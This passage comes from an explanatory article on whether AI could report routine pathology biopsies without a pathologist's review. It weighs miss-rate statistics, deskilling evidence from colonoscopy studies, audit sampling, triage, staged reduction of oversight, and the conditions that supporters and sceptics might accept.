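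Even that may be optimistic, because Dippel and colleagues set the thresholds using the same slides on which they measured the results. A threshold that caught every rare case in their collection might miss some elsewhere. They also had only 200 slides with rare findings, so even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand and missed none, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.5%. The model also does not distinguish healthy tissue from common diseases, so a second tool would have to do that before a laboratory could issue a report without a pathologist's review.

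### How many cancers a test would need

By the rule of three, a tool has to find about 3,000 cancers without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If it misses one, it has to be tested on about 4,750 cancers to support the same claim. Saraf and colleagues tested their prostate tool on 109 malignant slides, less than 4% of the 3,000.

At Cambridge's rate of 40 cancers and precancers in 18 months, one hospital would need more than 110 years to collect 3,000. Fifty hospitals of the same size could collect that many in a little over two years, or sooner if they also used archived slides. A large enough test is possible if hospitals pool their cases, but not for every type of cancer. The audit found only six lymphomas, so even 50 hospitals would need 15 years to collect 3,000 of them.

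Supporters could reasonably object that one in 1,000 is too strict. Cambridge sees about 27 of these cancers and precancers a year, so a tool with that miss rate would miss one every 37 years. At one in 100, it would miss one about every four years. Pathologists miss cancers too. In the Welsh study of stomach biopsies, the software flagged one that a pathologist had signed out as a benign ulcer. Nash and colleagues propose that autonomous software should perform at least as well as human readers are expected to. To apply that standard, researchers would have to measure how often pathologists miss cancers in the same biopsies. The duodenal audit did not measure this because nobody reread the slides.

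### Whether pathologists improve on the software

Deciding whether AI could issue reports on its own requires comparing AI alone with a pathologist using it, but researchers often compare pathologists with and without AI. In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, pathologists using the software were right in 91.7% of readings, while the software alone would have been right in about 97.7%. Pathologists corrected the software's errors in about 26 readings and rejected its correct answers far more often.

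Leiby and colleagues found the same pattern for stain interpretation, but their software had an advantage because it was trained on the collection that supplied the reference labels.

Saraf and colleagues compared their prostate software with the consensus of 11 pathologists who worked without AI. The pathologists missed two of the 109 malignant slides and the software missed none, but the software wrongly classified three of 41 benign slides as malignant, while the pathologists misclassified two. Differences this small could be due to chance. No pathologists in the study used the software, so the study cannot show whether pathologists using it would have done better than the software alone.

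The lung and stain results are evidence against the assumption that adding a pathologist always makes the diagnosis safer. But all of these tests used a fixed question about selected images, with answers scored against a reference standard. A pathologist in a hospital can order another stain, call the surgeon, or notice that the tissue seems to come from a different organ than the label says. Software could answer the test question better than a pathologist and still miss a problem it wasn't designed to detect.

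El-Khoury and Zaatari describe how a model with one narrow task, finding breast cancer in lymph nodes, became noticeably less accurate in a new diagnostic setting, although it had been trained on images from several hospitals. They also cite a review of 100 studies of AI in pathology, many of which had a high risk of bias. To find out whether some reports could be issued without a pathologist's review, researchers would need to run the software on consecutive routine cases and have an independent panel compare its answers with the reports that pathologists signed out after using it.

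### Loss of skill

If software reports most normal biopsies, pathologists may become worse at recognising disease without it, or at knowing when to overrule it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

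The drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter, because a missed adenoma can become cancer. But the study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

A newer trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

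| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they used the AI, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. The trial cannot rule out a modest loss, such as a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. The trial also measured a different outcome from the Polish study, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase.

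Neither study tested autonomous reporting. The doctors still examined every patient, whereas under autonomous reporting pathologists would stop seeing most normal biopsies. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see mainly abnormal X-rays would lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees would never properly learn it. Gibbs raises a similar concern about expectations, because a pathologist who usually sees cancer in prostate biopsies approaches the next one differently from someone who reports endometrial biopsies, which are mostly benign.

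There is no direct evidence from pathology that using AI erodes doctors' skills. Sánchez searched for studies of this effect in doctors and found direct evidence only in the Polish study. A laboratory could collect its own evidence by having pathologists read the same kind of archived test set, without AI, before it introduces autonomous reporting and every year afterwards.

### Checking a sample of the cleared cases

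Laboratories can have pathologists read only some of the cases. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that software has called normal. This would also keep radiologists familiar with normal images and give trainees practice.

Rereading a random sample of cleared biopsies can reveal common errors but is likely to miss an overlooked cancer. If software missed one of the 27 or so duodenal cancers and precancers that Cambridge sees in a year, pathologists who reread a random 10% of the cleared biopsies would have a one in ten chance of finding it. They could improve the odds by rereading more of the biopsies that the software had cleared by a narrow margin. The laboratory could also mix archived cancer slides in with the new ones, and check later whether any patients with cleared biopsies had developed cancer.

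### Reading only the flagged or uncertain cases

A pathologist could instead read every case except those the software rates most likely to be benign. Xu and colleagues simulated this with their breast model, BRAVE, on frozen sections taken during surgery. At the team's own hospital, BRAVE cleared 68 of 101 cases and missed no cancers. At three other centres, it cleared 1,062 of 1,994 cases with a negative predictive value of 98.9%, so about 12 of the cleared cases were malignant.

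Twelve errors would be serious because a surgeon who believes the tissue is benign may end the operation. Pathologists normally examine permanent slides of the same tissue later and would probably find most of the missed cancers, but some of those patients would need a second operation. Even at the team's own hospital, where none of the 68 cleared cases had cancer, the true share of cancers among cleared cases could be as high as 4%.

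Cervical screening provides a precedent. In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, an automated system that could set aside up to a quarter of smears as needing no human review, so American laboratories have been able to issue some negative results that nobody had checked by eye. However, patients have repeat smears, and a later one may catch a missed abnormality, whereas someone whose duodenal biopsy is reported as normal may never have another.

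Triage is more cautious because pathologists still read everything. It removes much of the argument based on delay, at least for cancer, but does not reduce the number of slides they read.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A laboratory could also hand over cases to AI gradually. For example, a pathologist could approve every report before release for the first 100 patients, review reports after release for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

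The stages are reasonable, but the case numbers are far too small. Only about three of 500 duodenal biopsies would contain cancer or flat dysplasia, so software that misses a third of such cases would still have a 30% chance of missing none in the first 500. A laboratory should move to the next stage only after the tool has processed a set number of cancers, however many patients that takes. In the first stage, the software could run while pathologists reported every case without seeing its output. Hospitals would then have an independent diagnosis for each biopsy and could pool the results.

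The laboratory would also need to decide in advance when to go back a stage, for example after a missed cancer, a new scanner or an unexplained rise in the share of biopsies that the software clears.

### Conditions each side might accept

Supporters accept many limits. Shenoy and colleagues would restrict automation to normal and coeliac biopsies, screen request forms for warning words, and audit each hospital's usual mix of diagnoses beforehand. Nash and colleagues want an agreed definition of "normal", evidence from every patient group on which hospitals will use the software, continuous monitoring, and clear rules on liability. They would label AI reports, let patients opt out, and let doctors ask for a radiologist's opinion.

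The College of American Pathologists has not named any conditions under which a report could go out without a physician's approval. Other pathologists are more open to change. Syed Hoda of NYU Langone Health told Bristow's panel that the profession itself should decide which tasks to delegate and when the evidence is sufficient. His department does not use AI for routine diagnosis because it has not seen enough evidence that the tools work reliably there. David West, who runs the digital pathology company Proscia, expects pathologists to hand over more tasks to AI as trust grows but to keep signing reports.

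Both Hoda and the supporters could plausibly accept a trial limited to a single type of biopsy in which cancer is rare. After a silent phase that included thousands of cancers pooled from many hospitals, the software would clear only the biopsies it most confidently classed as normal. Pathologists would read every biopsy with a worrying patient history, an empty request form or unusual-looking tissue. They would also keep reading some normal biopsies to maintain their skills. The hospital and the manufacturer would accept liability for the cleared cases.

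Patients might still refuse to have their reports issued without a pathologist's review. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. If most patients opted out, pathologists would still have to read most of the biopsies.
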